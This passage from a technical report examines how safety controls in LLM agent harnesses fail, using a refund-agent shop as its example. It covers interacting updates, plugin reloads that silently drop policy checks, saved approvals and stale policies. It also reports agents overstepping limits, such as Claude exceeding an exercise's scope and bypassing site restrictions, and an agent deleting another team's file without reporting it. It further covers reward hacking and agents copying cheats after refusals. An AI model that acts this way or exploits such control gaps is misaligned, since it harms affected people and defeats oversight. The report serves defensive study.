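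Testing either update alone reveals no problem. The danger comes from a rule that covers a whole category, because its effect grows whenever someone adds to that category. This is usually safe if the rule restricts actions, as the shop's check on all tools that return money does, but if the rule grants access, each addition should prompt a review of who gains it.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same four-way comparison on three benchmarks, using the model Qwen3-32B. Each test used one request and two updates to different parts of the harness, with no attacker. A pair of updates was eligible only if the original harness was safe and each update alone was both safe and useful. They counted an eligible pair as a failure only if the agent behaved unsafely with both updates and there was evidence from the run that this behaviour depended on the combination.

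| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible pairs | Failures among eligible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |

Some failures appear only when three updates are combined. Finding them requires comparing eight cases: the original harness, each update alone, each pair, and all three together. A failure counted only if the first seven cases were acceptable, so testing every pair would not have caught it. There were 15 such failures in 138 eligible sets on AgentDojo and 3 in 578 on Agent Security Bench.

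The study shows that such failures happen without an attacker, but it does not measure how common they are in practice, which Zhang and colleagues say was not their aim. All 600 AgentDojo tests used variants of one task, a refund calculation, with the same new tool, so the 22 failures on that benchmark may have few separate causes. The 18.2% comes from only 11 pairs. The table also shows that testing updates separately is useful, since this alone ruled out most of the pairs on two of the benchmarks.

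### Why testing every combination becomes impractical

Suppose a harness has 10 memories, 10 prompts or skills, and 10 tools. To count the combinations that draw on at least two of these groups, with at most one item from each, note that each group contributes either nothing or one of its 10 items. That makes 11 choices per group and 11³ = 1,331 selections. One of these is empty and 30 contain a single item, which leaves 1,300 combinations. With n items in each group, the number is

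```
(1 + n)³ − 1 − 3n = n³ + 3n²
```

Doubling each of the three groups from 10 to 20 items raises the total from 1,300 combinations to 9,200. Each update also requires more testing. Adding an eleventh memory creates 11² − 1 = 120 new combinations, because it can be combined with up to one item from each of the other two groups. If any number of the original 30 items can be active at once, there are 2³⁰ possible sets, more than a billion. Counting different orders of the same controls separately raises the number further. Chen and colleagues tested 65 of the 19,045 ordered stacks of up to four that they could have built from 13 defences.

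Ordinary software testing has a partial solution. The US standards agency NIST reports that most software failures involve only one or two factors, and that it has seen none that needed more than six. A single test can also cover many combinations. If the 30 items are on/off settings, one test sets all of them and so covers 435 pairs of settings. The number of tests needed to cover every pair therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo state the general case in *Software Fault Complexity and Implications for Software Testing*: if no fault needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n conditions is effectively exhaustive.

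This helps less with agents. A fault may appear only with a particular customer request, and the model may behave differently when it gets the same request again. Six conditions also may not be enough for an agent, because that number is a rule of thumb from conventional software.

Designers who know which combinations of capabilities are dangerous can calculate whether a system allows them, without testing each one. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, treats a system as a set of capabilities and rules for combining them. For example, if one agent can read customer records and another can email outsiders, a system with both can leak the records. The calculation starts with the capabilities present, adds everything the rules allow and repeats until nothing new appears. It is fast, but it can find only the dangers that someone has described in a rule. Spera works for a vendor and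 has a provisional patent on the method. He acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades.

### Checking combinations during a run

Zhang and colleagues avoid checking most combinations by checking only those that occur while the agent is working. Their monitor keeps a map of items that might affect each other. When the harness changes, the monitor looks for possible new combinations near the changed item on the map, and a small model discards the implausible ones. During a run, the monitor waits until every item in a recorded combination is active, then checks the proposed action before it takes effect. In the example with Bob, the check would happen when an action involved both his new permission and the new account.

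| Method | AgentDojo failures left | Agent-SafetyBench failures left | Agent Security Bench failures left | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 22 of 157 | 2 of 11 | 19 of 1,243 | None |
| Check every action | 1 of 157 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 1,243 | 80.5 to 139.5 seconds |
| Monitor | 2 of 157 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1,243 | 19.8 to 32.5 seconds |

The monitor checked only 20.1% to 33.6% of actions but prevented nearly as many failures as checking every action. It also did better than two methods that test the harness after an update. Those methods left 6 and 8 failures on AgentDojo. Such tests can find only the combinations that their test tasks trigger.

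Twenty seconds is still a long time to add to a customer's refund. The results are probably optimistic too, because the monitor's safety check used the same criteria as the benchmarks that scored it. The shop has no ready-made criteria, so it would have to write its own rules or rely on a learned reviewer, with the errors that involves. The monitor also can't check a combination that is missing from its map.

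### One decision service or several contracts

Kästner and colleagues describe two general ways to handle unforeseen interactions. Designers can isolate components so that they affect each other only through controlled channels, or they can choose a safe default for conflicts. For example, a self-driving car that receives different target speeds from its cruise control, emergency braking and map can take the lowest. Similarly, Claude Code applies the strictest decision from its hooks and rules.

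A shared decision service, like the one in Shaw's Oathpost system, is a natural place for such a default because it can combine facts from several controls and store the history of the run. But the service depends on what the other components send, and Oathpost allowed calls when the destination was missing. A shared service also can't prevent an adapter from changing the account after the decision.

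Contracts deal with those gaps, and each component has to state only its own assumptions and guarantees. Apel and colleagues showed that this can work for the email program. Their encryption rule records whether a message arrived encrypted and reports an error if the program later sends it unencrypted, so it catches the fault without mentioning the forwarding feature. The drawback of Zheng and Yang's version is that every component needs keys, a common format and an agreed condition for each value it may change, and someone has to maintain the trusted directory.

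Neither a shared service nor contracts automatically prevent the failure with Bob. If the rule gives the group access to every account, a shared service will allow Bob's request, and contracts will pass his permission to the bank. Under either approach, a narrower grant that lists the accounts for each task would stop him.

A shared service is the better starting point for a small shop that controls most of its own software. The service should refuse requests with missing facts and make its decision after the last translation, when the request already contains the real account number. The connection to an outside payment company still needs a contract, but it can be a simple one. The shop sends the identifier of the original payment with each refund, and the payment company guarantees the money goes back only to the account or card that made that payment, so no adapter has to supply an account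 number.

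## Replacing or reconfiguring a control while the agent runs

A test of all the shop's controls together covers them only as they were that day, and people keep changing them while the agent serves customers. Several harness updates can interact, as they did when Bob gained access to the company account, but a single routine change can also unintentionally weaken another control.

| What changes | Example in the shop | What can go wrong |
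|---|---|---|
| Policy text | A manager lowers the refund limit from $150 to $100 | The agent pays a $120 refund that the check allowed an hour earlier |
| A plugin instance | A developer changes a setting, and the harness reloads the refund check | The new instance runs after another control, or starts with an empty running total |
| A filter model | A developer installs a newer classifier | The new model scores text differently, so the old threshold blocks too much or too little |
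| Saved approvals | A clerk answers "always allow" | Another control treats later requests as already decided |

The new control has to take the old one's place in the path of each call and receive any information the old one collected. The change also has to preserve pending decisions, such as a refund waiting for a manager. The shop may also replace the agent's model, which changes what the agent requests but not how the controls check those requests.

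### When a component is safe to replace

Engineers had this problem with ordinary software long before agents. Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues give an example in *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*. A web portal gets a security token from an authentication component and passes it to a processing component, which asks the authentication component to verify it. If an engineer installs a new authentication component with stronger encryption after the old one has issued the token but before anyone has verified it, the new version can't read the token and the session fails, even though both versions work correctly. The swap looks safe because the authentication component is idle between issuing the token and verifying it.

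Kramer and Magee proposed a stricter condition, called quiescence, in 1990. A component is quiescent when it is idle, every transaction that might still need it has finished, and no other component can start a new transaction that needs it. In the example, the portal and the processing component have to finish their current sessions and then wait until the swap is over. This is safe but disruptive. A refund in the shop may wait overnight for a manager, so a developer might have to wait until morning to replace the refund check.

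Baresi and colleagues suggest a less disruptive condition called version consistency. Each transaction, including everything it triggers in other components, must run entirely with the old version or entirely with the new one. The engineer can make the swap once the component is idle and no unfinished transaction that has used the old version will need it again.

That condition counts an update as correct if a transaction in progress during the update follows either the old specification or the new one. This is fine for encryption but not enough for a security control. If a shop lowers its refund limit because of fraud, the condition still allows a $120 refund to finish under the old policy, even though it exceeds the new limit.

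Their definition of an update also includes a function that turns the old component's state into the starting state of the new one. For the refund check, this function would carry over the running totals. They prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an update is correct, even if the component is idle and the new version works after an ordinary shutdown and restart. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests and on conditions that are stricter than necessary.

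### How PatternOps examined five harnesses

In *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how routine operations affect controls in five released harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents. They analysed the source code of 14 independently written plugins, 11 for DeepSeek Harness and 3 for OpenCode, and ran 10 of them.

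In their procedure, PatternOps, the researchers first write down what a control is supposed to do and who requires it. They then identify what the control depends on, such as its order among other plugins or stored information. Finally, they link the records of each action, such as the proposed edit, the operator's answer, the policy decision and the changed file. In matched comparisons, they kept the task and the policy the same and changed one operation or one arrangement of the controls. Scripts usually replaced both the model and the operator so that every run proposed the same actions.

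### The mode switch that moved the policy check

DeepSeek Harness sends each tool call through a queue of plugin hooks. By default, the hooks run in the order they were registered. A hook can pass the call on or return a final answer, in which case the remaining hooks don't run.

Xia and colleagues installed a policy plugin called Governance and an approval plugin called Tool Approval. The policy plugin can run in observe mode, which is meant for calibration, or in enforce mode. Its documentation describes how to switch from one to the other, and this is what happened:

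1. The researchers arranged the queue so that the policy hook ran first. In observe mode, it evaluated the one edit they tried.
2. They switched to enforce mode. The harness discarded the running policy plugin and created a new instance.
3. The new instance registered its hook at the end of the queue, behind the approval plugin.
4. The scripted model proposed an edit that the policy prohibits. The approval plugin asked the operator, who said yes, and this answer ended the queue.
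5. The edit went ahead without a policy decision.

The policy evaluated none of the five edits proposed after the switch. Both plugins remained active, and the plugin manager gave no warning. The policy plugin still blocked a forbidden file read, because the approval plugin handled only edits and let reads through. An operator who tested the policy with a forbidden read would have concluded that it was working.

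Turning the approval plugin off and on again moved it to the back of the plugin order, and the policy then evaluated all five edits. The next mode switch undid this. With the same plugins and the same final settings, the policy therefore evaluated either all of the edits or none, depending on what the operator had done earlier.

Restarting the harness didn't help either. In all 24 starts where the researchers recorded the order, the approval plugin registered first, although the configuration file listed the policy plugin first. Judging by the code, each plugin registers as soon as it finishes loading, whatever its place in the file.

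The loss also occurred with real models. When five models chose their own actions with the approval plugin in place, the policy evaluated all 28 of their file reads but none of their 28 edits. In a longer task, a model added a feature to an existing program, and its work passed all 390 of the program's tests. The policy had evaluated none of the 19 actions it should have covered after the switch, so good work does not show that the controls were applied.

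The shop could easily make the same mistake. A careful developer would run a new refund check in observe mode for a week before enforcing it. If switching modes moved the check behind the manager's approval, the manager could refund, with one click, an order that had already been refunded in full.

### The saved approval that made a reviewer abstain

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a permission stage that decides whether to ask the user about an action. The Permission Reviewer plugin applies a policy at that stage. When there were no saved approvals, the plugin evaluated every test edit, at the start and after a reload.

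The scripted operator then answered one question with "always", which saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The policy prohibits the next edit, but it took effect without evaluation in all four runs. Revoking the saved rule restored evaluation. In two other runs, the operator answered "once", and the reviewer evaluated every later edit.

The reviewer worked as documented. It reviews only requests that would otherwise go to the user, and the saved rule had marked the edit as already allowed, so the reviewer did not check it. The mistake was relying on this plugin to enforce a policy that the user's approval must not override.

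Xia and colleagues compared several other arrangements with the saved rule in place. They included an edit that OpenCode's own configuration forbids, and edits that the policy refers to a person:

| Arrangement | Ordinary edits evaluated | Forbidden edit evaluated | When the policy wants a person to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer modified to include allowed requests | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | Asks, but also asks about edits the policy allows |
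| Researchers' check just before the tool runs | 6 of 6 | 1 of 1 | Refuses the edit, because it can't ask |
| ACP, an existing plugin | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | Runs the edit without a new question |
| ACP modified to ask again | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | Asks |

ACP evaluated every edit but still let through one that needed a person's decision. A test therefore has to check what the harness does with each verdict as well as count the evaluations. In Claude Code, a hook's refusal overrides an allow rule. After the researchers saved an allow rule, a hook plugin called Hookify still evaluated both test commands and blocked the destructive one.

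### Preventing an effect and evaluating every attempt

The best arrangement depends on what the operator wants from a policy check. The weakest requirement is that no prohibited action takes effect. A stronger one is that the check returns a decision before any covered action runs. The strictest is that the check evaluates every attempt, including those that another control rejects.

In one test, the researchers placed a policy check after the whole plugin queue in DeepSeek Harness. The check prevented every prohibited edit but evaluated only four of the six, because the operator had already rejected the other two. This placement meets the first two requirements but fails the third.

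The shop can enforce its refund rule without running the policy check on every attempted refund. If a manager rejects a $900 refund before the check runs, no money is lost. But if the shop also uses the check's records to detect fraud or tune its limits, the rejected attempts may be the most informative ones. In that case, the policy check has to run before any control that can end the call.

### Provenance lost in a reload or a summary

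A check can remain in place after a configuration change but lose the information it needs. Airlock, another plugin for DeepSeek Harness, labels each source an agent reads as trusted or untrusted. Xia and colleagues gave it a rule that blocks edits while an untrusted source is in the context. They then changed only the destination for Airlock's log messages, which made the harness reload the plugin. The new instance had no labels, so it treated the context as the user's own input and allowed the edit.

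The labels can also disappear during compaction, when the harness shortens a long conversation by summarising the older part and keeping the most recent part word for word. Airlock blocked the edit when the untrusted text was in the summarised part, because the summary inherited the text's label, but allowed it when the text was in the part kept word for word. The tested versions of the harness had renamed the fields that describe which messages a summary replaces, and Airlock still used the old names.

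The researchers built several repairs and tested them on compaction alone and on compaction followed by a reload:

| Where the labels are | Blocks the edit after compaction | Blocks it after compaction and a reload | Allows edits with no untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the plugin, with the field names corrected | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rebuilt from the conversation history at each decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |
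| In a journal saved outside the plugin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nowhere; the plugin refuses any summary it can't trace to its sources | Yes | Yes | No |

Correcting the field names fixed the fault the researchers found, but the labels were still stored in the plugin, so the next reload deleted them. The option with no stored labels blocked all eight dangerous edits but also all four harmless ones, which would make the agent useless after its first summary.

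A control can fail safely when it loses its state. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) describes a different DeepSeek Harness plugin, which lets an agent change a file only if the agent has seen the current version. In Ji's test, reloading this plugin also erased its record, but the next write failed until the agent had read the file again. Airlock, by contrast, treats a missing label as a sign that nothing is wrong. The shop's refund check should work like the file plugin. If a new instance has no running total for an order, it should look up the payment records or refuse the refund, rather than assume that the total is zero.

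### Approvals and work in progress

The path of a tool call sometimes changes while a decision about that call is still pending. Xia and colleagues tested two forms of approval in Deep Agents, a harness from LangChain. Batched review presents all the tool calls in one model output to the operator together and records a rejection as a message. The harness normally reads that message and withholds the rejected call. Per-call review requests approval when each tool runs.

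The difference matters because middleware can send calls directly to the tools, skipping the step that withholds rejected calls. The researchers ran 18 scripted workflows covering approval, rejection and no answer. Half of them used per-call review, which never failed on either route. Batched review worked on the normal route but failed in four of its six direct-route workflows. In three of those, the tool ran before anyone had been asked, and in the fourth it ran after the operator had rejected the call.

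Per-call review adds to approval fatigue because a person has to make decisions more often, but it is still the better choice for a refund. The shop could show a manager several refunds on one screen, as long as the harness checks the manager's decision on each refund right before paying it.

Pending requests survived a restart of the Deep Agents workflow when the new run used the same saved state, but were lost when it started with an empty store. Completed actions must also be recorded. When the harness saved each tool call's result separately, resuming after an approval didn't repeat any calls. When the researchers grouped a finished edit with one still awaiting approval, resuming repeated the finished edit, and the program no longer compiled. With a similar grouping, the shop agent could pay the same refund twice.

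An outdated copy in memory can cause the reverse problem. Ensemble, a plugin that lets OpenCode agents share messages, kept delivering new items to a member after storing the member's status as shut down. After a restart, the plugin refused that member. According to the code, the running plugin checks a copy in memory that never expires. The shop should therefore not keep its list of approved managers only in the refund check's memory.

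### Repairs and what they cost

The researchers also tested ways of keeping the policy check in the path of every edit in DeepSeek Harness. In this table, the starts with a single edit were in observe mode:

| Arrangement | Edits evaluated after a fresh start | Edits evaluated after the mode switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original plugins | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Changing the mode without replacing the policy plugin | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
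| Packaging the policy plugin as a single module | 1 of 1 | 0 of 5 |
| Always placing the policy hook first | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Asking for approval after all the plugin hooks | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 |

Changing the mode in place keeps the queue's current order, even if that order has been wrong since startup. Packaging the plugin as a single module lets it register first at startup, but switching modes still creates a new instance that goes to the back of the queue.

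The last two arrangements worked in both tests because neither depends on which plugin registered last. Placing the policy hook first is simpler, but the tests didn't cover two plugins that are both set to run first. Asking for approval after the queue uses the harness's own approval prompt instead of the approval plugin. This arrangement required a read-only mode in which the agent needs wider permission even for edits that the policy allows, and it fails if any earlier plugin returns a final decision.

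The approval plugin can also pass calls on to the policy plugin. One called AgentGuard does this after the operator approves a call, and in the tests the policy evaluated every edit regardless of the plugins' order in the queue. According to AgentGuard's code, though, calls that AgentGuard itself refuses end before the policy evaluates them. Another fix is to make the approval plugin wait until the policy plugin is ready. This also kept the order in the tests, but if the policy plugin never becomes ready, both plugins stop working.

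Rebuilding provenance from the history also means rewriting some tests. The repaired Airlock failed 41 of its 390 existing tests because their simplified stand-in for the harness gave no access to the history, which is a problem with the tests more than with the repair. A journal outside the plugin avoids the need to rebuild provenance, but the shop has to protect this extra file and keep it in a format that new versions can read.

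Running a test action after every change is the easiest precaution, and it would have exposed the lost coverage in DeepSeek Harness. The test must use the kind of action the control guards, since a forbidden read passed while edits went unchecked. The shop could send a test refund above the limit to a dummy account and check that the log records a verdict with the right policy version. A refusal alone isn't enough, because another control may have caused it. Each test covers only one route to the payment service, so the shop needs a test for every route.

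Xia and colleagues chose cases to cover different ways of combining controls and storing their state rather than sampling at random, so their results show that these losses happen in released software but not how often. The DeepSeek Harness versions were previews for developers. Scripts supplied the operator's answers in every run and the model's actions in most. Several of the repairs exist only in the study. Nearly all the operations took place while no edit was in progress, so a change in the middle of a call may cause failures that the researchers couldn't observe. These limitations cast little doubt on the result for the mode switch, which caused the same loss across several releases, with live models, and without any of the researchers' code in the harness.

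### Policy versions

A check in the right place can still apply an outdated policy. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) changed the policy while groups of agents were working. Half of the 240 cases required an action that the new policy permits, and the other half tested an action that it forbids.

| How the agents handled the change | Forbidden actions carried out | Permitted actions carried out |
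|---|---|---|
| Used the policy they had already read | 120 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the policy again before proposing an action | 1 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, and a check compared versions | 0 of 120 | 83 of 120 |

Rereading the policy prevented all but one mistake. The version check stopped that one but also rejected 37 permitted actions, apparently because their records of version and origin didn't satisfy it. In a separate test, the agents got one chance to correct an outdated proposal, and none of the corrected proposals passed. Models recorded the full origin of an action in 69% of cases, while the harness, the software around them, did so every time. The paper's results therefore suggest that the harness, rather than the model, should attach the policy version to a call.

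Suppose the shop's refund limit is $150 in version 8 of its policy and $100 in version 9. The check allows a $120 refund under version 8, but version 9 takes effect while the refund waits in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a check that rejects such an authorisation at the moment of execution if its version is out of date or can't be verified. The harness may then request a new decision under the current rules, which would hold this refund for a manager.

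*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends requiring two signatures before a policy is loosened, but letting a tighter policy take effect immediately and informing the people responsible afterwards. This is sensible in an emergency, although a tighter policy can also do harm. For instance, it may block a payment after the agent has told the customer that the money is on its way.

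The same paper explains how to undo a faulty policy. If a typing error in version 9 sets the limit at $1,000, the shop should publish the text of version 8 as version 10 and cancel every permission issued under version 9. Restoring version 8 under its old number would require all the checks to accept that number again, which would also make them accept any old permissions the shop has since revoked.

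It would be better to catch the error before version 9 goes live. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes running a new rule in shadow mode, where its decisions have no effect, and replaying saved cases under the old and new policies. The reviewer can then read a list of the cases that the new policy would newly allow, refuse or send for review. The newly refused cases need a close look too. Of the 67 systematic changes that Shivakumar and colleagues made to policies written for Agenra, 5 allowed too much, 22 blocked legitimate tasks and 2 did both.

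### Approvals that outlive their reasons

A manager's approval can become outdated in the same way as a policy. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approval faults that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other 5, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it. For example, one product carried out a queued action after its owner had tightened the policy.

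Santos-Grueiro also found that LangChain's approval middleware and the OpenHands toolkit don't reread the approval policy when an approved tool runs. To measure the effect, he withdrew a customer's permission just before the agent's first change to an account. Without a check at that moment, five models made 13 unauthorised changes in 15 runs, and the benchmark's scorer gave full marks for all 13. The models made no unauthorised changes when a check was tied to the change itself.

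This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payment. The payment service could check whether an approval is still valid, but the manager might withdraw it between the check and the payment. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation that the payment service uses up in the same step as it pays. The reservation resembles the single-use permit in Zheng and Yang's design.

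A reservation can remain valid for a short time after its approval ends. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment happens at most τ + 2ε seconds after the approval service issued the reservation. With a lifetime of 30 seconds and clocks accurate to one second, that limit is 32 seconds. A shorter lifetime lowers the limit, but more reservations for legitimate refunds then expire before they are paid when the payment service is slow.

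The check must also confirm that the same approval is still valid and matches the current order. Suppose a manager approves a refund, the customer changes the order, and the manager approves the refund on the changed order but then withdraws that second approval. If the check tests the two conditions separately, it will find a valid approval (the first) and an approval that matches the current order (the second), and the refund will go out although no valid approval covers it.

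### Refusing actions during the change

While the harness is replacing a control, there may be no control at all. In Ji's test, someone outside the agent changed a file while the plugin was unloaded, and the agent then overwrote that change without having seen it. The harness has to hold every action that depends on the missing control until the new one is ready. For the refund check, the shop could do this in six steps:

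1. Stop new refunds, but let the agent continue to look up orders and answer questions.
2. Let payments that have already started finish, and save the refunds that are waiting for a manager.
3. Install the new check and load its running totals from the payment records.
4. Send one test refund that it should allow and one that it should hold, by every route to the payment service.
5. Look for both verdicts in the log, under the new policy version.
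6. Check the waiting refunds again under the new policy, then allow new ones.

If a test fails, refunds stay off until somebody finds out why. Pausing refunds is a limited form of quiescence, because it stops only the actions that need the check and doesn't wait for every conversation to end. Customers may wait a few minutes longer for their money. A shop that can't accept that delay could run the old and new checks side by side for a while and pay only the refunds that both allow, provided both use the same running total.

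## How learned model behaviour limits what separation can guarantee

Suppose every refund goes through the check, the check has the current policy and correct facts, and no payment can go out while somebody replaces the check. Then a refund that the policy forbids will never reach a customer, whichever model runs the agent and whatever the ticket contains. But the model still chooses among the refunds that the policy allows, and some of those are wrong.

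### Permitted actions and intended actions

Let P be the set of actions that the policy permits at a given moment, and I the set of actions the shop would want if it knew all the facts. Complete mediation gives the shop this guarantee:

```
every action that runs is in P
```

This holds even if an attacker controls the model completely. The shop would prefer a guarantee that every action that runs is in I, but the first guarantee implies the second only if P contains nothing outside I. Refunds show all four possibilities:

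| | Intended (in I) | Not intended (outside I) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted (in P) | $60 for a cable that arrived broken | $60 for a cable that works, because the customer lied |
| Not permitted (outside P) | $240 for the broken headphones, before a manager approves | $5,000 for a customer who claims to be the administrator |

The check stops everything in the bottom row, including the legitimate $240 refund, which has to wait for approval. The model determines how often the agent makes the mistake in the top right. The guarantee also covers only actions that run, so an agent that never issues refunds would satisfy it.

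The shop can shrink P by adding rules, but each rule needs a fact to check. No record shows whether the cable is broken, so the honest request and the dishonest one reach the check with the same tool, a valid order and the same amount, and the check has to treat them alike. Zheng and Yang proved the same for requests that differ only in a field some component has dropped. The shop could get the missing fact by making customers return the cable first and having the warehouse record its condition, but honest customers would then wait a week for $60.

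Even without such a rule, the guarantee limits the possible loss. Suppose the agent can refund only orders with an open ticket, 200 orders a day have one, and no order can receive more than $100 without a manager. The agent can then pay out at most $20,000 a day without approval. If it pays an average of $60 on each order and 1% of these refunds are wrong, the shop loses $120 a day. With a worse model that is wrong 5% of the time, the shop loses $600. The controls set the $20,000 limit, but the actual loss within that limit depends on the model's behaviour.

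Researchers measure a similar gap called reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". Reward hacking is hard to count because human inspectors and model judges both make mistakes. Efroni plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the model evaluation company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent needed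 permission to delete files for this job, so a permission check on the delete command alone would not have prevented the mistake, but a check for whether the file was in use would have.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The network allowed the model to connect to them.

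With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The task was a hacking exercise, and the testers had switched off the misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how a refund agent would behave, but it shows how much a broad permission can leave to the model.

Complaints from ordinary users are mostly milder. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of the reports as overeagerness, 6.6% as unauthorised access and 1.4% as misuse of credentials, and rated 40.7% as harmless and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the events. If the labels are roughly right, people complain far more often about agents that do too much with the access they have than about agents that obtain new access.

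### Instructions and data in one representation

A database can receive a command and a customer's name separately and work out the command's structure before inserting the name, so nothing in the name can become part of the command. A language model receives the system prompt, the ticket and the tool results as one sequence of tokens, and converts them all into numbers of the same kind. Special markers show where each part begins, but the model has only learned from examples to treat the parts differently. Training can make the model very unlikely to obey instructions in a ticket, but cannot rule this out as the database does.

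The shop could measure how well a model separates system prompt instructions from ticket text by testing it with a harmless instruction, such as ending the reply with the word "blue". It would run the model 100 times with the instruction in the system prompt and 100 times with it in a ticket. A model that obeys 98 times in the first case and 3 times in the second separates them well. The shop needs both numbers, because a model that ignored every instruction would get a perfect score on the tickets.

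Most published figures measure how often an injected instruction makes an agent do what the attacker wants. This rate has fallen a great deal for some models. *Overview*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, puts that model's rate at close to zero, down from about 20% for earlier models.

Other current models remain easy to attack. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts". This is probably the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, since 94.3% of 15 is not a whole number. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 17% of the time. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, but they cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Resisting injected instructions and tending to stay within the user's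 intentions are therefore separate properties, and the shop has to test for both.

Even perfect separation would not protect the shop from a customer who lies. The sentence "my headphones arrived broken" contains no instruction, but a useful agent has to treat it as grounds for a refund. CaMeL keeps the ticket away from the model that plans the work, but the claim of damage still has to reach the program as a value, and it may be false.

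### The same effect through another permitted tool

A policy forbids actions to prevent their effects. It succeeds only if no permitted action, or series of permitted actions, leads to the same result.

If the check refuses the $240 refund, the agent could instead give the customer $240 in store credit, which a rule for all tools that return money would also catch. It could send a second pair of headphones free, which that rule would miss because no money moves. Or it could email the customer a promise that the full refund is coming. The email tool has no amount to check, but the shop may have to honour the promise or disappoint the customer.

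The shop can deal with the first two by limiting the total value a customer receives per order. Refunds, credit and replacement goods would all count towards the same limit, whichever tool the agent used. This works because each of them can be priced, but promises and private information have no fixed price. An agent can also reveal a customer's address in an email, a delivery note or a comment on a ticket, and a check that recognises an address in one format may miss it in another.

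Agents take such alternatives even without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four categories. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that a website had put behind a token or a fee, or to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. In the other two, it exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

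Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier. The report lists kinds of behaviour without giving rates, so it can't show how often an agent would do this in ordinary work.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). Those evaluations no longer depend on the model's choice of which sites to leave alone. The shop can likewise remove tools that are only convenient, but it can't take email away from an agent that has to answer customers.

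### What a model does after a refusal

When a check blocks a call, the harness normally reports this to the model, and the refusal becomes part of the context for its next decision. There are four broad possibilities:

| Response | After the refused $240 refund | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The agent tells the customer that it can't pay | Safe, but the customer may never get the money |
| Ask | The agent sends the request to a manager | What the shop wants |
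| Retry | The agent requests the same refund again | Harmless if the check always gives the same answer |
| Try something else | The agent offers $100 now and the rest as store credit | May be a sensible correction or a way around the rule |

A fixed rule can refuse the same call every time, but a learned reviewer may judge a reworded request differently, which gives a persistent agent more chances. Of the ways an agent can respond to a refusal, making a different call is the hardest to control, because the agent may be correcting a mistake or working around the rule, and the two can look alike.

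Refusals often help, as they did when FORGE blocked calls by an airline's agent and returned the reasons. Most of those refusals identified a mistake, and the agent could finish the customer's request without repeating it. The result may be different when the forbidden action is the easiest way to finish the task.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied something closer to that case. In 17 preregistered experiments, 20,111 agents built on six leading models worked on automatically checked tasks and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In experiments that changed only the cheat's label, most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected.

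A verdict on submitted work differs from a blocked tool call, so the 34% does not estimate how many agents would try to get around a refund check. But the result suggests that when a rejected attempt is recorded, other agents can learn from the record how to make it. If several of the shop's agents share a memory, refused calls should be kept out of it and written to the audit log, where investigators can find them. Successful workarounds should be handled the same way, because on a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

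The wording of a refusal also affects what the model does next. "Refunds are limited to $100" may lead it to split a larger refund into smaller payments. The running total would stop these, but the agent would waste several calls and might promise the customer money in the meantime. A better message is "This order needs a manager's approval for any further refund, and the request has been sent", because it gives the model a legitimate next step and no dollar limit to work around.

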